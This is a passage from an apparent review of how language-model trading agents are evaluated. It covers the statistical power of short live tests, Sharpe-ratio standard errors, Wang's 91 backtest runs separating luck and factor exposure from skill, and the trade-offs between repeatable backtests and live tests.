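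All 50 agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 bought the chip maker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Of the ten agents that could not communicate with any other, five bought TSMC at the same price in the same second. The overall result depended heavily on two industries, with a gain of about $122,000 on energy shares and a loss of about $112,000 on chip shares, so the same agents might have looked skilful in another week.

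The agents' instructions set an end date of 16 October, but the accounts stopped trading on 11 October and the analysis ends on 9 October. Nothing suggests that Fayaz and colleagues stopped because of the results, but in such a short test, a few more days could have changed the results considerably.

### How slowly evidence accumulates

The length of a test limits what it can show, however carefully the organizers run it. A Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y, so for a strategy with a true yearly ratio of S,

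expected t-statistic ≈ S × √y

A test needs about (1.96 / S)² years to reach an expected t-statistic of 1.96. Even then, the strategy has only a 50% chance of passing, because the actual t-statistic will, by chance, fall below its expected value half the time. For an 80% chance, the expected t-statistic has to be about 2.8.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Expected t-statistic after 50 trading days | Years until it reaches 1.96 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
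|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 15.4 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would be very good, yet it would fail to beat the risk-free rate in about a third of 50-day tests and reach a t-statistic of 1.96 in only 6% or 7% of them. A worthless strategy would reach that threshold in 2.5% of tests. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a strategy works, and failing it is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

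The next table applies the formula to the live tests. Cryptocurrencies trade every day, so they have 365 trading days a year, compared with about 252 for shares.

| Test | Real money? | Length | Expected t-statistic if the true Sharpe ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | No | 240 trading days | 0.98 |
| LiveTradeBench | No | 50 trading days | 0.45 |
| Agent Market Arena, shares | No | 42 trading days | 0.41 |
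| HKU currency test | No | Six weeks | 0.35 |
| DX Research Group, first fleet | Yes | 21 days | 0.24 |
| Fayaz and colleagues | No | 7 trading days | 0.17 |

Trading more often does not solve this. Barton and colleagues found that treating every trade as a separate observation made their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow, because trades opened on the same day depend on the same market movements. They now count days instead of trades. One of their p-values also rose from 0.0067 to 0.19, then fell to 0.0277 as new data arrived, which illustrates why checking results repeatedly requires a test designed for that.

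The analyst can learn somewhat faster by scoring her forecasts instead of the profits from them. Suppose the rank correlation between her 500 forecasts and the actual returns averages 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from month to month. After 12 months, the expected t-statistic is 0.03 / 0.10 × √12, or about 1.0. It reaches 1.96 after 43 months.

A significant result can come sooner, but it may have little to do with skill. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a test by Steven Edwards, who had GPT-4o play 100 investors with different philosophies. Each picked 50 US shares, and Edwards formed a portfolio from the 50 most popular. Over 561 trading days from January 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the portfolio earned 29.5% a year, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. The alpha was about 10% a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

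This was a post-cutoff test rather than a forward test, and Edwards does not attribute the alpha to skill in choosing shares. When he asked the model for a list without giving it any investor's philosophy, 92% of the shares were the same, mostly companies that the media often mention. The portfolio held many large technology companies during a boom in AI shares, which the six factors in his regression may not have fully captured. The t-statistic makes chance an unlikely explanation for the result in that period, but it does not show whether the same shares would have done well in a different market.

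### Luck and exposure in 91 backtest runs

Wang tried to separate skill from luck and factor exposure by running six language models through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026, for a total of 91 backtest runs. Two runs of the same model differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, which was one sign of luck. Another was that the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, almost exactly what the formula gives for a test of about one year (1.96 on either side). A run with a measured ratio of 1 could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

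Wang then compared the agents with much simpler ways of investing. The table shows the average return of the best and the worst of the six models in each period, using runs with names and dates hidden.

| | 2020 | 2022 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | +25.4% | +1.4% | +8.1% |
| Worst model | +0.9% | −8.4% | −0.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

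In 2022 all six models lost less than the index fund, but this may not reflect skill. They held only 44% of their money in shares on average, and an investor who held the same proportion and kept the rest in Treasury bills would also have avoided more than half of the market's loss. In the crash of 2020, the agents cut their holdings from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low, and had raised them to only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

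To measure such effects, Wang split each run's return into alpha and the parts due to four factors: the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. He added up the absolute values of these parts, and in the median run factor exposure made up 78% of the total. No run had a significant alpha, although about four or five of 91 independent runs with no true alpha would normally cross the 5% threshold by luck.

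The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative than the result of any single run, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A large positive alpha for these agents is therefore unlikely, at least in the three periods tested. A small positive alpha remains possible in other market conditions.

Wang also tested individual decisions. He replaced each share that an agent bought or sold with a random share from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Agents without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the average run ranked at the 54th. Seven runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%. By chance, four or five would fall in each group, so the results lean only slightly towards the top.

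These agents used one general prompt, public prices and published headlines, and traded only the largest US companies. An agent with private data or a better signal could do better. Wang's results also show why return alone is a poor measure of such an agent. An instruction to keep 30% in cash when the market looked risky lowered the average proportion of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points, without improving its choice of stocks. In a falling market, this instruction alone could raise a model's ranking by return.

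### Repeatable backtests and live tests

Wang argues for repeatable backtests because each live trading day happens only once. A model released in 2027 can't be tested live on the same 50 days as GPT-4.1 in LiveTradeBench, and an organizer can't wait for a crash whenever a new model appears. With a backtest, Wang could run every model through the same crash and change one thing at a time. For example, he removed all headlines from 18 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run that had them. The average return changed by −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7, so the headlines had no measurable benefit.

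Some of these advantages do not require old data. An organizer can run ten copies of each model in a live market, with and without headlines, as long as they all start together. Repeated runs also add no market history, so Wang's 91 runs cover just three periods. Even if his agents had done well, readers could not have been sure they would do well in a fourth.

Yu and colleagues prefer live tests because a model cannot have read about prices that do not exist yet. Wang used backtests, and his agents had no significant alpha. If they had succeeded, a sceptic could have attributed the success to recall or hindsight, despite Wang's precautions. That objection is much weaker against the result he found, because recall and hindsight normally make a strategy look better.

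Researchers can use a repeatable backtest to quickly reject an agent that does no better than chance, and to find out which part of an agent affects the result. An agent that does well in a backtest still needs a live test, where it could not have known the outcome. A post-cutoff backtest such as StockBench provides stronger evidence than an ordinary backtest but weaker evidence than a live test.

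Organizers can also make a live test partly repeatable by saving the exact information each agent received at every decision. Barton and colleagues did this for 416 decisions over seven days in June 2026, and later gave the same information to three language models. All three fell short of the best achievable return by an average of between 263 and 264 basis points, a difference far too small to rank them. The saved information has the correct timing, because the program recorded it as it arrived. But the training data for a model developed in 2027 may include what happened in June 2026, so researchers would have to test that model for recall before adding it to the comparison.
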